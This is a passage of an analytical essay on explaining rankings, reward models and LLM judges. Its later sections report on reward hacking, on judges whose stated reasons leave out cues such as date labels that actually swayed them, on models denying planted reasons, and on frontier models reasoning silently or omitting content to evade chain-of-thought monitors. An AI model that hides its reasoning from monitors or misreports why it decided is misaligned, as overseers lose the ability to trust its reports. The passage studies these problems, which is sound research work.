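Jabbari therefore compared two kinds of higher target: a common one for everybody and personal ones chosen by an algorithm. In one experiment on Californian income data, with places for 40% of people, personal targets got 51% of the rejected people in when each was allowed a large change. The average change was 1.11, measured as distance in standardised features. A common target got about the same percentage in with an average change of 0.61. Personal targets reached the highest success rates, but common ones often required less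 change at low and medium success rates.

Each rejected person who gets in takes the place of someone who was accepted. If 51% of the rejected 60% get in, they take about 31 of every 40 places, so roughly three quarters of the people originally accepted must lose theirs. Jabbari acknowledges that accepted people may lose out but does not include this harm in the objective. The algorithm can also withhold advice from people whose predicted gain is small for the effort required. On another dataset, it advised 84% of the eligible men and 67% of the eligible women.

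The advice works better for each person who follows it when fewer people do. On German credit data, 31% of rejected people succeeded when everyone followed Jabbari's recommendations. When only half followed them, 21% succeeded, about two thirds as many.

Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi (2025), in *Your Recourse, My Loss?*, consider several lenders with limited capacity. The advice that is easiest for each person to follow might send everyone to the same lender, so they have a central planner match people to lenders in the way that takes the least total effort. This helps when other lenders have room, but it doesn't add capacity. Yang and Zhu also simulate applicants who keep retaking an admissions exam marked out of 340. Their marks rise at first and then level off near the maximum, while the admission standard rises with them.

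### Checking a counterfactual

The strongest argument for counterfactuals is that anyone who can run the ranker can check them. The college can change Eli's essay mark to 4, sort the applicants again and see whether Eli draws level. There is no similarly simple test for the claim that the essay "contributed 0.78" to an order. Checking a counterfactual also requires no access to the inside of the ranker, so the method suits commercial search engines, where researchers rewrite documents, and reward models, where they rewrite AI answers. A counterfactual can also show a lower-ranked person what to do to rank higher, which an attribution doesn't.

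But the check confirms only what the ranker would do in one altered case. If the college sorted applicants by essay alone, one more essay point would also bring Eli level with Dia. The same counterfactual is therefore true of two different rankers, so we can learn little from it about how either computes its order.

Giving several counterfactuals partly answers this objection. Half a grade point would help Eli under the real formula but not if only the essay counted. A reader who learns that half a grade point is worth as much as one essay point can even work out that grades have twice the weight. For a neural ranker, though, such comparisons may hold only for small changes to the same document.

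### Too many answers

*From Intrinsic to Counterfactual* (2021) acknowledges that many changes could reverse a ranking and looks for the closest one. But "closest" depends on the cost function, and whoever chooses that function can influence which reason the user hears. A college that wanted to draw attention away from its essay marking could define the closest change as the one with the fewest points, and report only the half grade point.

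In *Local Stability of Rankings*, Campbell and Moskovitch (2026) consider all the minimal changes together, so they don't have to choose a cost function. A change that reverses the order is minimal if no other such change is at least as small in every feature and smaller in at least one. For Eli, the minimal changes are half a grade point, one essay point and every combination on the straight line between them.

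The size of these changes also shows how secure a lead is. In Campbell and Moskovitch's invented university ranking, the top university would fall to third with four fewer publications in computer systems, but to fourth only with 17 fewer. The top three are therefore close together and well ahead of the rest, which their places alone don't show. This seems to me the best reply to the objection, although with many features the list of minimal changes would be long and hard to read.

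### Unnatural edits and gaming

Like the hybrids used to explain pairs, a document with a missing sentence or 13 extra words may be unlike anything in the ranker's training data. CREDENCE removes whole sentences to keep the grammar intact. The similar documents it presents avoid the problem because they are real, but they make the explanation less precise. Two real documents usually differ in many ways, so the user has to guess which difference mattered.

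Counterfactuals can also show people how to game the ranker. Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *One Word is Enough*, raised a document's rank in up to 91% of trials by inserting a single word. Chandna and Sen reply that attackers try to deceive a ranker with disguised edits, while their own method is meant to reveal what a document lacked. The same list of words could still be used for either purpose.

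The danger of revealing these counterfactuals depends on the feature. A college wants applicants to write better essays, so it loses little by telling Eli to write one, but a search engine gains nothing when website owners stuff their pages with missing words. The search engine's developers could still use these counterfactuals privately to find and fix the ranker's weaknesses.

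## Why a reward model prefers one AI answer to another

Chatbot developers have particular reason to look for such weaknesses in their reward models, because training can pass them on to the chatbot. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward model favours length, flattery or bold text, the chatbot may produce more of these, whether or not its answers improve. But the reward model outputs only a number, so developers can't tell from a score of 3.1 whether the answer was correct or merely sounded confident.

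Such unwanted preferences are common. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy in choosing it over an incorrect one dropped by an average of 22.6%. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) examines five style biases, including a preference for answers with many paragraphs.

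These researchers knew which preferences they were looking for. Explaining why a reward model put one particular answer above another is harder, because two answers usually differ in many ways. The main approach is to rewrite the answers and see how the scores change.

### Rewriting the winner and the loser

In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) have GPT-4o rewrite both answers along 15 attributes: avoidance of the question, appropriateness, assertiveness, clarity, coherence, complexity, correctness, engagement, harmlessness, helpfulness, informativeness, neutrality, relevance, sensitivity (the handling of private information) and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o picks out the relevant words in an answer, then edits around them to make the winning answer worse or the losing answer better.

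Jiang and colleagues score each rewritten answer with the reward model and compare its score, s, with that of the other original answer. A rewrite is a counterfactual if it flips the preference. This happens when a rewritten winner W′ scores below the original loser L (s(W′) < s(L)), or when a rewritten loser L′ scores above the original winner W (s(L′) > s(W)). If the reward model still prefers the same answer, the rewrite is a semifactual.

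The experiments used three small reward models, two with 0.4 billion parameters and one with 1.4 billion, and 150 pairs of answers from each of three datasets. The method found at least one counterfactual for each answer in 80% of pairs about helpfulness, 69% of pairs about harmlessness and 33% of pairs from HelpSteer2, a dataset with much longer answers. Two methods that rewrite answers without using attributes did so in at most 26% of pairs on any dataset. The comparison favors the new method, since only its rewriter had instructions to improve the losing answer.

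Adding up the flips over many pairs shows which attributes a reward model is generally sensitive to. On the harmlessness data, one of the small models, v2, stood out because it flipped most often when GPT-4o made the winner more harmful, more willing to answer, less neutral or less careful with private information. Its developers had trained it, but not the other two, on that dataset, so the method seems to have detected a real difference.

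Flip rates also depend on how far apart the two original scores were. If a reward model usually scores the preferred answer only slightly higher, almost any rewrite will flip the preference, and the model will look sensitive to everything. This could be why the largest of the three models appeared more sensitive than the others on every attribute when GPT-4o improved the losing answers in HelpSteer2.

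The individual rewrites also showed that the three small models had a strange preference for rude answers. When users asked harmful questions, the winning answer was often something like "What do you mean?", and GPT-4o tended to make it less appropriate by inserting "the hell". In the 110 such cases that Jiang and colleagues collected, the small models preferred the rude version 51% to 75% of the time. Two stronger models with 8 billion parameters preferred it 30% and 15% of the time.

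The attribute labels are less reliable than the flips. In one pair, a user asks about betting on dog fights. GPT-4o rewrote the losing answer five times, to improve its appropriateness, correctness, harmlessness, neutrality and relevance in turn, and each time it added an argument against such betting. The score rose in all five cases, but these are not really five separate reasons. This kind of overlap is likely because the instructions ask for an answer that is better overall as well as on the named attribute.

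### Why rewrite twice?

A rewrite meant to change one attribute of an answer can change other things too, even when the instructions forbid it. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) noticed in *RATE* that GPT-4o corrects typos almost regardless of what it is asked to change. Comparing the original with the rewrite then combines the effect of the attribute with the effect of better spelling.

Their solution is to rewrite the answer a second time, restoring the attribute, and to leave the original out of the comparison. For an answer that has the attribute, the two estimates of its effect are:

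single rewrite: s(original) − s(rewrite)

double rewrite: s(rewrite of the rewrite) − s(rewrite)

Both texts in the second line have been through GPT-4o, so both have corrected spelling and the side effect cancels out.

Reber and colleagues tested this with an attribute that shouldn't affect the score, namely whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typing errors to the reviews that started with one. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, also fixing the errors, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote that version to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. The single-rewrite method, which compares the original with the first rewrite, would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. The double-rewrite method compares the two rewrites and correctly gives an effect of zero. Across all the reviews, the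 single-rewrite method's error grew as they added more typing errors, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right average if the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and add to the score separately from the attribute. The first assumption is doubtful for attributes such as helpfulness, since making an answer more helpful usually lengthens it and making it less helpful shortens it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) addresses this problem for vagueness by having a model first rewrite an answer to be vague, then instructing it to write a precise version of roughly the same length.

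Double rewriting also changed the results for real reward models. Comparing the average scores of long and short answers suggested a strong preference for length, but double rewriting gave a much smaller effect. Reber and colleagues conclude that length bias may be mostly an artefact of the simpler method. Fein and colleagues nevertheless found a significant effect of length in all five of their models. An older model favoured wordy solutions to maths problems, while several newer ones penalised them, apparently because their developers had overcorrected. However, they produced the wordy solutions with a single rewrite, so side effects of the rewriting may account for some of this.

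A double rewrite measures an average effect over many answers, which Reber and colleagues distinguish from explaining one comparison. A reward model may favour confident answers on average and still have ranked A above B for some other reason.

### Looking beyond a fixed list

Both methods need someone to name the attributes in advance. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) describes an automated search for attributes, which found one that few people would have thought of. A language model reads scored answers and suggests attributes the reward model might favour. Other language models write versions of the answers with and without each suggested attribute, and the search continues with variations on the most promising suggestions. An attribute counts as a bias if the reward model favours it and a stronger AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, does not.

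The target was a leading reward model with 8 billion parameters from the Chinese company Skywork. One search began with the suggestion that the model gave higher scores to answers with typing errors, then moved on to doubled words, but both ideas were wrong. The next variation, extra spaces between words, raised the score by an average of 0.91 points on questions about politics. The final version, triple spaces, raised it by 0.41, and the judge almost never preferred answers with them.

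Another search used questions about invented events and found that the model favoured answers with a short quotation from a named official. Wang and colleagues suspected a more general bias, so they tested invented details of any kind. Adding these raised the model's score by 2.52 points, though the judge preferred the answers with them only 16% of the time. An explanation can therefore pass its test and still describe only one case of a broader preference.

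Ten of the 17 candidate biases that reached the final test held up for both the reward model and the judge. Wang and colleagues point out that a chatbot may never learn some of them, because it would first have to produce features such as triple spaces during training.

### An explainer that learns from the reward model

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, also let a language model propose behaviours freely, but they explain individual pairs and use the test results to train the model that makes the proposals. A proposal might be "Directly answers the question before providing additional context." The training has five steps:

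1. GPT-4o writes explanations for 4,825 pairs of answers, and a small language model, the explainer, learns to imitate them.
2. The explainer proposes several behaviours for each of 4,000 pairs, knowing which answer won.
3. Another language model looks for evidence of each behaviour in both answers. It discards any behaviour that is not clearly stronger in the winner.
4. A language model adds each remaining behaviour to the loser and removes it from the winner, changing as little else as possible. The reward model scores both rewrites. A proposal passes if the loser's score rises and the winner's score falls.
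5. The explainer trains again on these results, which make it more likely to produce the kind of proposal that passes both tests and less likely to produce the kind that doesn't.

The finished explainer can propose behaviours for a new pair without any rewriting. It is a separate model that describes the reward model, so its explanations differ from the reasons a model gives for its own choices.

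He and colleagues tested it on 300 new pairs for each of three reward models, with three proposals per pair. The table shows what share of the proposals passed both tests when the explainer had 4 billion parameters.

| Source of the proposals | FsfairX | Skywork (1.7 billion parameters) | RM-Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes from Jiang and colleagues | 21% | 23% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 35% | 38% |
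| Explainer before step 5 | 32% | 27% | 38% |
| Explainer after step 5 | 48% | 41% | 43% |

Training on the reward model's responses clearly helps, though less for RM-Mistral than for the other two. Making the explainer bigger does not reliably help. For FsfairX, explainers with 8 and 12 billion parameters reached only 44% and 45%.

The first row is not a fair test of the contrastive method, because He et al. had GPT-4o choose three of the 15 attributes for each pair before any rewriting. Jiang et al. try all 15 and use the reward model's scores to find which ones matter. The comparison with GPT-4o is more informative, although only the explainer had a chance to learn from the test.

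He and colleagues also gave an AI judge each proposal and asked which of the two answers fitted it better. For FsfairX, the judge picked the winner 92% of the time with the trained explainer's proposals and 75% with GPT-4o's. The proposals therefore describe the winner well, but the test doesn't involve the reward model, so it can't show that the qualities they describe affect the reward model's preference.

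### When more than half fail

Even for FsfairX, 52% of the trained explainer's proposals fail at least one of the two tests. About 27% fail only one, and about 25% fail both. These percentages are consistent with a total of 900 proposals, so the failures probably include behaviours that were not clearly stronger in the winning answer and were never tested with a rewrite.

The tests are also lenient, because any change in the right direction counts, however small. If rewriting moved scores up or down at random, a quarter of the rewritten proposals would pass both tests. The 48% is well above that, but some of the passes are probably luck.

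A developer therefore can't rely on a single explanation without testing it, which means rewriting both answers and scoring them again. The explainer was supposed to save that work. The explainer still helps by suggesting better explanations to test, and if it proposes three for a pair of answers, at least one may well pass.

Passing both tests offers some protection against the side effects that worried Reber and colleagues, even though He and colleagues rewrite each answer only once. Suppose a behaviour is worth e points and rewriting itself adds c points, perhaps by fixing errors. Adding the behaviour to the losing answer changes its score by e + c, and removing it from the winning answer changes that answer's score by −e + c. Both tests succeed only if e is larger than the absolute value of c. So a side effect that is the same in both directions can't by itself make a behaviour pass both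 tests.

A side effect of rewriting can still distort the result if it differs between the two directions. One user asked why cattle can fly, and the losing answer was muddled about whether they can. To make the answer more direct, the rewriter added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start. The score rose from 0.30 to 3.03, but the new sentence also made the answer clearer and more accurate, so the increase may not be due to directness alone.

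### Moving a score and causing a preference

A double pass is stronger evidence that a behaviour can change the reward model's score than that it explains why one answer beat the other. The check in step 3 rules out behaviours that both answers share equally, as Lipton's condition requires. But two answers can differ in many ways that each affect the score a little, and the test doesn't measure whether any of them was enough to decide the order.

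In the cattle example, the winner scored 7.06 and the loser 0.29, a lead of 6.77 points. Giving the loser a direct opening reduced the lead to 4.03 points. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model would still prefer the winner with a probability of 98%. Making the winner less direct lowered its score by only 1.31 points. Both edits narrowed the lead, as expected if directness matters, but most of the lead must come from something else.

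He and colleagues report the scores for four other pairs of answers, each with three behaviours that passed both tests. A rewrite reverses the preference only if it changes the score by more than the original difference between the two answers' scores.

| Question | Winner's lead | Largest rise from adding | Largest fall from removing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which animals are predators? | 3.68 | 1.21 | 1.03 |
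| How many legs does a MacBook have? | 6.73 | 5.73 | 2.29 |
| What do red and blue make? | 1.14 | 1.10 | 3.28 |
| Solve 2v − 24 + 26 = 0 | 2.42 | 1.31 | 3.59 |

Only four of the 24 rewrites reverse the preference: all three removals for the question about colours and one for the equation. The other 20 leave it unchanged, and Jiang and colleagues call such rewrites semifactuals.

The contributions don't add up to the lead either. For the MacBook question, adding the three behaviours one at a time raised the loser's score by a total of 12.76 points, nearly twice the winner's lead. Removing them one at a time lowered the winner's score by a total of 3.31 points, about half the lead. All three behaviours concern explaining what a MacBook is, so adding any one brings much of the benefit of the others.

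The equation provides the best evidence of a cause. The correct value of v is −1, but the winning answer gives 24 and the losing answer gives 4. Removing the winner's step-by-step working lowered its score enough to put the loser ahead, so the winner's lead depended on working that led to a wrong answer. However, the working makes up most of the text, so the reward model may have been responding to its length.

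Counting only reversals would be a stricter test, but it wouldn't always show which behaviour mattered most. In the question about colours, the winner led by so little that removing any of the three behaviours put it behind. Reporting the size of each change next to the winner's lead would be more informative. A reader could then see that directness was a minor factor in the cattle example and that the working was a major one for the equation.

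He and colleagues call the share of double passes "faithfulness", but the test uses only scores, so it can't show how the reward model computes them. Studies of the features inside reward models address that question.

### Training the biases out

To find biases, it is enough to know that a behaviour can move the score. He and colleagues looked for pairs in which the reward model disagreed with human judges and kept the behaviours that passed both tests. For RM-Mistral, this produced six biases:

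- padding the answer with extra words
- using polished or technical language
- repeating the user's own details back to them
- covering more than the user asked for
- sounding decisive
- adding precise figures for uncertainty

They then tried to remove the biases they had found in each reward model. They took pairs of answers with known human preferences and had GPT-4o insert one of the biases into the worse answer. After discarding cases in which the rewritten answer was no longer clearly worse, they had between 528 and 811 pairs for each reward model. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary pairs and trained the reward model to keep preferring the better answer. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same total number of pairs, all of them ordinary.

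RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test resistance to such biases, and JudgeBench tests general ability to judge answers. The table shows the scores as percentages.

| Reward model | Benchmark | Original | Ordinary pairs | Pairs with biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| | JudgeBench | 58.6 | 59.4 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
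| | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| | JudgeBench | 63.5 | 61.6 | 62.2 |
| Skywork | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |
| | JudgeBench | 70.7 | 71.5 | 70.3 |

The biased pairs helped FsfairX and RM-Mistral, with little change in general ability. But on RewardHackBench, ordinary pairs alone produced 60% to 70% of the improvement. JudgeBiasBench gives better evidence that the biased pairs helped, since ordinary pairs account for only about a third of the gain for FsfairX and a fifth for RM-Mistral. Skywork, the best of the three at the start, barely improved.

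These results don't show that the explainer found the right biases. Padding and a confident tone are well-known weaknesses, and training against a standard list of such weaknesses might have worked just as well. Comparing the two approaches would settle this.

A reward model's higher benchmark scores may also fail to carry over to the chatbot trained with it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) trained a small chatbot with a reward model and a penalty for long answers. With the largest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the chatbot's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, training left confidence and accuracy at their original levels. The penalty had apparently shifted the pressure to score well from length to confidence.

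Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can show whether a correction removed a bias or only shifted the training pressure to other traits. The same corrected reward model can succeed with one chatbot and fail with another, because the two chatbots start out writing different kinds of answers. All three benchmarks in the table use fixed sets of answers, so they cannot show whether the six biases are gone. That would require training a chatbot with the corrected reward model and checking its answers for other changes, including in length, confidence and flattery.

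## Asking the ranking model for its reasons

RewardExplainer needs a second model to put a reward model's preferences into words, but a language model that ranks items can write its own reasons. Language models now rank documents, job applicants and other models' answers, and users can ask one why it ranked A above B. The reply may sound convincing whether or not it describes how the model reached its ranking.

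### Three ways to rank with a language model

Yan, Murawaki and colleagues (2026), in *Re³Rank*, divide language-model rankers by how many items they compare at once:

- Scoring one item: the model reads the query and a single document and gives the document a score. It can't take the other documents into account.
- Comparing two: the model reads two items and picks the better one. A separate procedure combines these verdicts into an order.
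- Ordering a list: the model reads many items together and outputs either an order or a score for each. It can weigh the items against one another, but it has to read a much longer text.

Researchers call these set-ups pointwise, pairwise and listwise too, though here the words describe what the finished ranker reads.

Search engines mostly use language models as rerankers, which reorder the best results of a faster search. Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, studied rerankers that read one passage and answer "true" if it is relevant and "false" if not. The passage's score is the probability of "true":

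score = e^t / (e^t + e^f) = sigmoid(t − f),

where t and f are the model's internal scores for the two words.

Many rerankers since 2025 write out their reasoning before they answer. *ReasonRank* (2025) instructs a model to think about a list of passages and then write an order such as 4 > 2 > 7. *REARANK* (2025) has the model analyse each passage separately before ordering them. Language-model judges often give a short reason with each verdict.

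### The case for stated reasons

Written reasons are much easier to read than a chart of word weights. They can also compare A with B directly if the model is given both items together. For example, the model can write that A answers the question while B only mentions the topic. A model that scores one item at a time can't make this comparison, because its input doesn't include B when it writes about A.

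The strongest argument for asking the model is that reasoning written before the verdict can help produce it, which no post hoc explanation can do. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and everything it has written so far can influence what comes next. In *Rank-R1*, Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a reranker to reason about the query and the candidates before ranking them. After reading examples of its reasoning, they concluded that the reasoning made the rankings easier to explain.

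There is also evidence from outside ranking that written reasoning is informative. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors that read a model's reasoning did far better than monitors that saw only its actions and final outputs, and that longer reasoning made models easier to monitor.

### Swapping the two answers

When a judge compares two answers, their order can affect its verdict. According to *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), judges often favour the earlier answer, a tendency known as position bias. The handbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the effect at up to 10 to 15 percentage points. Models that score each answer separately avoid this bias.

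The usual remedy is to ask the model twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and record a tie if the verdict changes. Another is to average the two results. In *Opening LLM Judges* (2026), which covers 50 judges, averaging raised accuracy on seven of eight benchmarks. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, accuracy rose from 63% to 70%.

Swapping the order of the answers is also a simple test of the judge's reasons. Suppose a judge prefers A when A comes first, saying A is "more concise", and prefers B when B comes first, saying B is "more thorough". Both descriptions may be true, but the answers are the same in both runs, so a difference between them can't explain why the verdict changed. Each reason names a difference, as a contrastive explanation should, but Lipton's condition also requires that difference to be a cause, and reading the reason doesn't show whether it was.

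A judge that picks A in both orders passes this test, but the reasons it gives could still be wrong. For example, it might have chosen A for its length but cited its clarity.

### Labels that move the verdict

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, looked for such unstated reasons by falsely labelling one answer as dating from 1950 and its rival as dating from 2025. The judge chose between the answers and gave a reason, then did the same with the labels swapped. The researchers used 100 pairs of factual answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of creative texts from LitBench.

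The shift in the table is how much more often a judge picked the first answer when it had the newer date than when it had the older one. "Mentioned" is the share of reasons that referred to the dates.

| Judge | Factual: shift | Factual: mentioned | Creative: shift | Creative: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 points | 0% | 16 points | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 points | 0% | 9 points | 1% |
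| Gemma 3 27B | 37 points | 46% | 31 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 points | 57% | 29 points | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 points | 0% | 14 points | 0% |

A sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, had the largest shift on creative writing, 71 points, and never mentioned the dates. The judges also tended to prefer answers labelled as written by a human to those labelled as written by a language model, but they mentioned these labels in at most about 2% of their reasons.

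Preferring the newer answer can be reasonable, since a scientific explanation from 1950 may be out of date. But the judge's stated reasons should then mention the date. Gemma's and Qwen's did so about half the time for factual answers and almost never for creative writing, although the dates affected their verdicts on creative writing nearly as much. A judge's reasons may therefore mention a cue in one kind of task and omit it in another.

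The mention rates include verdicts that the labels didn't affect, for which leaving out the dates was correct. Such verdicts could account for most of Gemini's omissions on creative writing, where the shift was only 9 points, but not for Claude 3 Haiku's.

The format of the test matters more, because Marioriyad and colleagues asked for the chosen answer before the reason. A judge that followed this order had already chosen when it wrote its reason. The results are strong evidence against trusting reasons written after a verdict, but we can't learn much from them about reasoning that comes before one. All six judges are also much less capable than current models.

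### Planting a reason

Researchers can test whether earlier reasoning affects the answer by editing that reasoning and letting the model continue. *RFEval* (2026) counts reasoning as faithful only if it agrees with the answer and changing it affects what the model then concludes.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, ran such an experiment on ranked lists. They asked three open models 50 questions such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century." Each question had one item that appeared in over 99% of normal answers, such as Einstein for this question. They then inserted a sentence into the model's private reasoning, as if the model had written it, giving a reason to leave that item out. Some reasons were plausible, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name, while others were extreme, such as hatred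 of humans.

Afterwards they asked the model, "Why didn't you mention Einstein?" The question specifies its foil, a list that includes Einstein. The table shows how often the item stayed in the list and how often the model, when asked, gave the planted reason as its own.

| Model | Planted reason | Item still listed | Reason admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Plausible | 44% | 35% |
| | Extreme | 26% | 5% |
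| Qwen3-235B | Plausible | 7% | 71% |
| | Extreme | 8% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | Plausible | 14% | 14% |
| | Extreme | 8% | 1% |

The planted sentences clearly changed the lists, so the models' reasoning did affect their answers. But when asked, the models usually gave some other explanation, such as wanting a greater diversity of fields. Someone who wants to know why a model left out Einstein should therefore look at the reasoning that came before the list rather than rely on a later explanation.

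Each sentence planted in the experiment contained a decision as well as a reason, as in "I should avoid Einstein because...", so the decision alone may have determined the models' output. Planting only the reason would show whether it has any effect.

The admission rates for DeepSeek-R1 may also be too low. Hao and colleagues describe 30,000 follow-up questions, one for every answer with a planted reason, so they would have included answers that still listed the item. DeepSeek-R1 omitted the item in only 56% of its answers after a plausible reason. If all its admissions came from those answers, it admitted the reason in about 63% of them. The same correction would raise its rate for extreme reasons only from 5% to 7%, so it would still rarely admit those.

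### Ranking without the reasoning

If a reranker uses its written reasoning to decide, removing that reasoning should make the ranking worse. Jedidi and colleagues tested this with rerankers that score one passage at a time. They trained one version on queries, passages and correct answers, and another on the same data with reasoning added. They then replaced the second version's reasoning with a single sentence, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking."

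The table shows NDCG for the first ten results, multiplied by 100, for models with 7 billion parameters. BRIGHT is a set of queries chosen because they require reasoning.

| Reranker | MS MARCO | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without reasoning | 62.4 | 31.0 |
| Trained to reason | 57.4 | 27.8 |
| Trained to reason, reasoning removed | 58.8 | 30.8 |

Removing the reasoning improved the ranking on both sets. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was an exception on BRIGHT, where its score fell from 15.6 to 11.6.

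Jedidi and colleagues' explanation is that written reasoning makes the scores too extreme. Once the model has written that a passage is relevant, it is almost certain to answer "true". On one set of queries, the reasoning version gave almost no passages a score between 0.1 and 0.9, while 21% of scores fell in that range with the reasoning removed. Intermediate scores help a ranker put partly relevant passages below fully relevant ones.

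This is also a problem for explanation. Suppose the model concludes that A and B are both relevant, with t − f equal to 6 for A and 5 for B. A then scores 0.998 and B scores 0.993, so A ranks first. The written reasons support "true" for both items and may not explain the small difference that decided the order.

In *Beyond Polarization*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same disadvantage in models with up to 32 billion parameters. After training, Qwen3-32B scored 73.7 without reasoning and 70.1 with it on queries from a 2019 search competition. They also trained the reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. These models then usually matched the non-reasoning models at judging whether a passage was relevant, but they still ranked passages less well.

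In their most informative experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give its answer twice, once before its reasoning and once after. The two answers were the same word, but the probabilities behind them differed. Ranking by the first answer scored 72.7, and ranking by the second scored 68.2. The model could therefore rank passages quite well before it had written any reasons, and writing them made its ranking worse.

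These NDCG figures don't show how many pairs changed places. Kendall's tau between the orders with and without reasoning would.

Reasoning seems more useful when the model reads the whole list. Yan and colleagues' reranker writes out its reasoning about all the candidates, and a second model scores each candidate by how much attention it receives from that text. (Attention is how a language model draws on earlier parts of its input.) Using the reasoning instead of the original question raised average NDCG from 80.3 to 82.2, but the version with reasoning also benefited from a second model.

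Yan and colleagues trained the reasoning only to improve the ranking, and they warn that people may not be able to read it. So the reasoning may not be a usable explanation, even if it affects the ranking.

### Reasoning that stays inside the model

Newer models may have less need to write down their reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, published their report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, in December.

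One study found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra with no written working solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model tested had managed about six minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better base models, which suggests that it will keep growing.

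Comparing two short answers usually takes a person a few minutes at most. A model that can silently do maths that would take a person 40 minutes could probably settle many such comparisons before writing anything. Its written reasons might still be accurate, but the verdict wouldn't depend on them. AISI's test used maths, and a model that can reason silently doesn't necessarily do so when it ranks. Still, the result weakens the argument that stated reasons can be trusted because the model couldn't have reached its verdict without them. That argument remains stronger for difficult comparisons, such as between two long proofs.

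The institute also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. They still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words, but a judge's reasons are usually much shorter. These tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models leave things out unprompted.

### Justifications and reports

Miller distinguishes between justifying a decision and explaining it. Similarly, a judge's stated reason can justify its ranking or explain what produced it. A justification can be useful even if it doesn't explain the ranking. If a judge writes that A gives the correct date and B does not, a reader can check the dates and decide whether A deserves to rank higher. But a hiring manager who wants to know whether a model penalised an applicant's age needs an explanation of what produced the ranking.

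Some training methods encourage justification. *DeAR* (2025) includes a prompt that gives a language model a finished ranking and asks for detailed reasoning to justify it. The responses are then used to train a reranker. Because the language model didn't choose the order, its responses can't be reports of how it chose. A reranker trained on them may still use its own reasoning when it ranks, but it has also learned how to argue persuasively for a ranking.

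Zhuang and colleagues trained Rank-R1 with relevance labels and no examples of reasoning. The training rewarded reasoning that led to good rankings, but it did not reward the model for describing its decision accurately to a reader.

A bad justification for a ranking can also be an accurate report of why the model made it. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes an earlier study by Wu and Aji in which language models preferred eloquent answers to more accurate ones and praised their style. Style is a poor reason to prefer a less accurate answer, but it may well have been the models' real reason. If developers trained models to give only respectable reasons, they might lose this evidence of how the models rank answers.

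### Testing a stated reason

Defenders of stated reasons can reply that a reason is a claim about the model that other people can test. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that researchers should check whether written reasoning represents a model's decision process before using it as evidence. It also points to training methods that make the written steps have more influence on the answer.

One good test of a model's stated reason is whether it predicts the model's choices on altered pairs. If the stated reason for preferring answer A to answer B is that only A cites its sources, removing the citations from A, or adding equally good ones to B, should make the model less likely to choose A. Swapping the order of the two answers should make no difference, since the stated reason doesn't mention their positions.

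The test also needs edits that should have no effect. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) uses some edits that alter what a text claims, for example by removing a hedge or changing "some" to "all", and others that change only its length or formatting. If adding bold text affects the judge as much as removing the citations does, the stated reason leaves out something important.

The reason should also help people predict the judge's other choices. A test could show one group the original pair and the verdict, show a second group the judge's reason as well, and ask both to predict the judge's choices on altered pairs. "A is better written" would probably help very little. "A cites its sources" gives a more specific prediction and is easier to prove wrong.

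As with reward models, an edit can weaken a judge's preference without reversing it. The test should therefore use the judge's probabilities where they are available, or repeat the question many times and count the verdicts. Success would show that the judge responds to citations, but not that it reached its verdict by the steps it wrote down. A developer who wants to catch a judge reasoning badly needs those steps, though a user who only wants to know what made A win may not.

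## Building rankers that can be read

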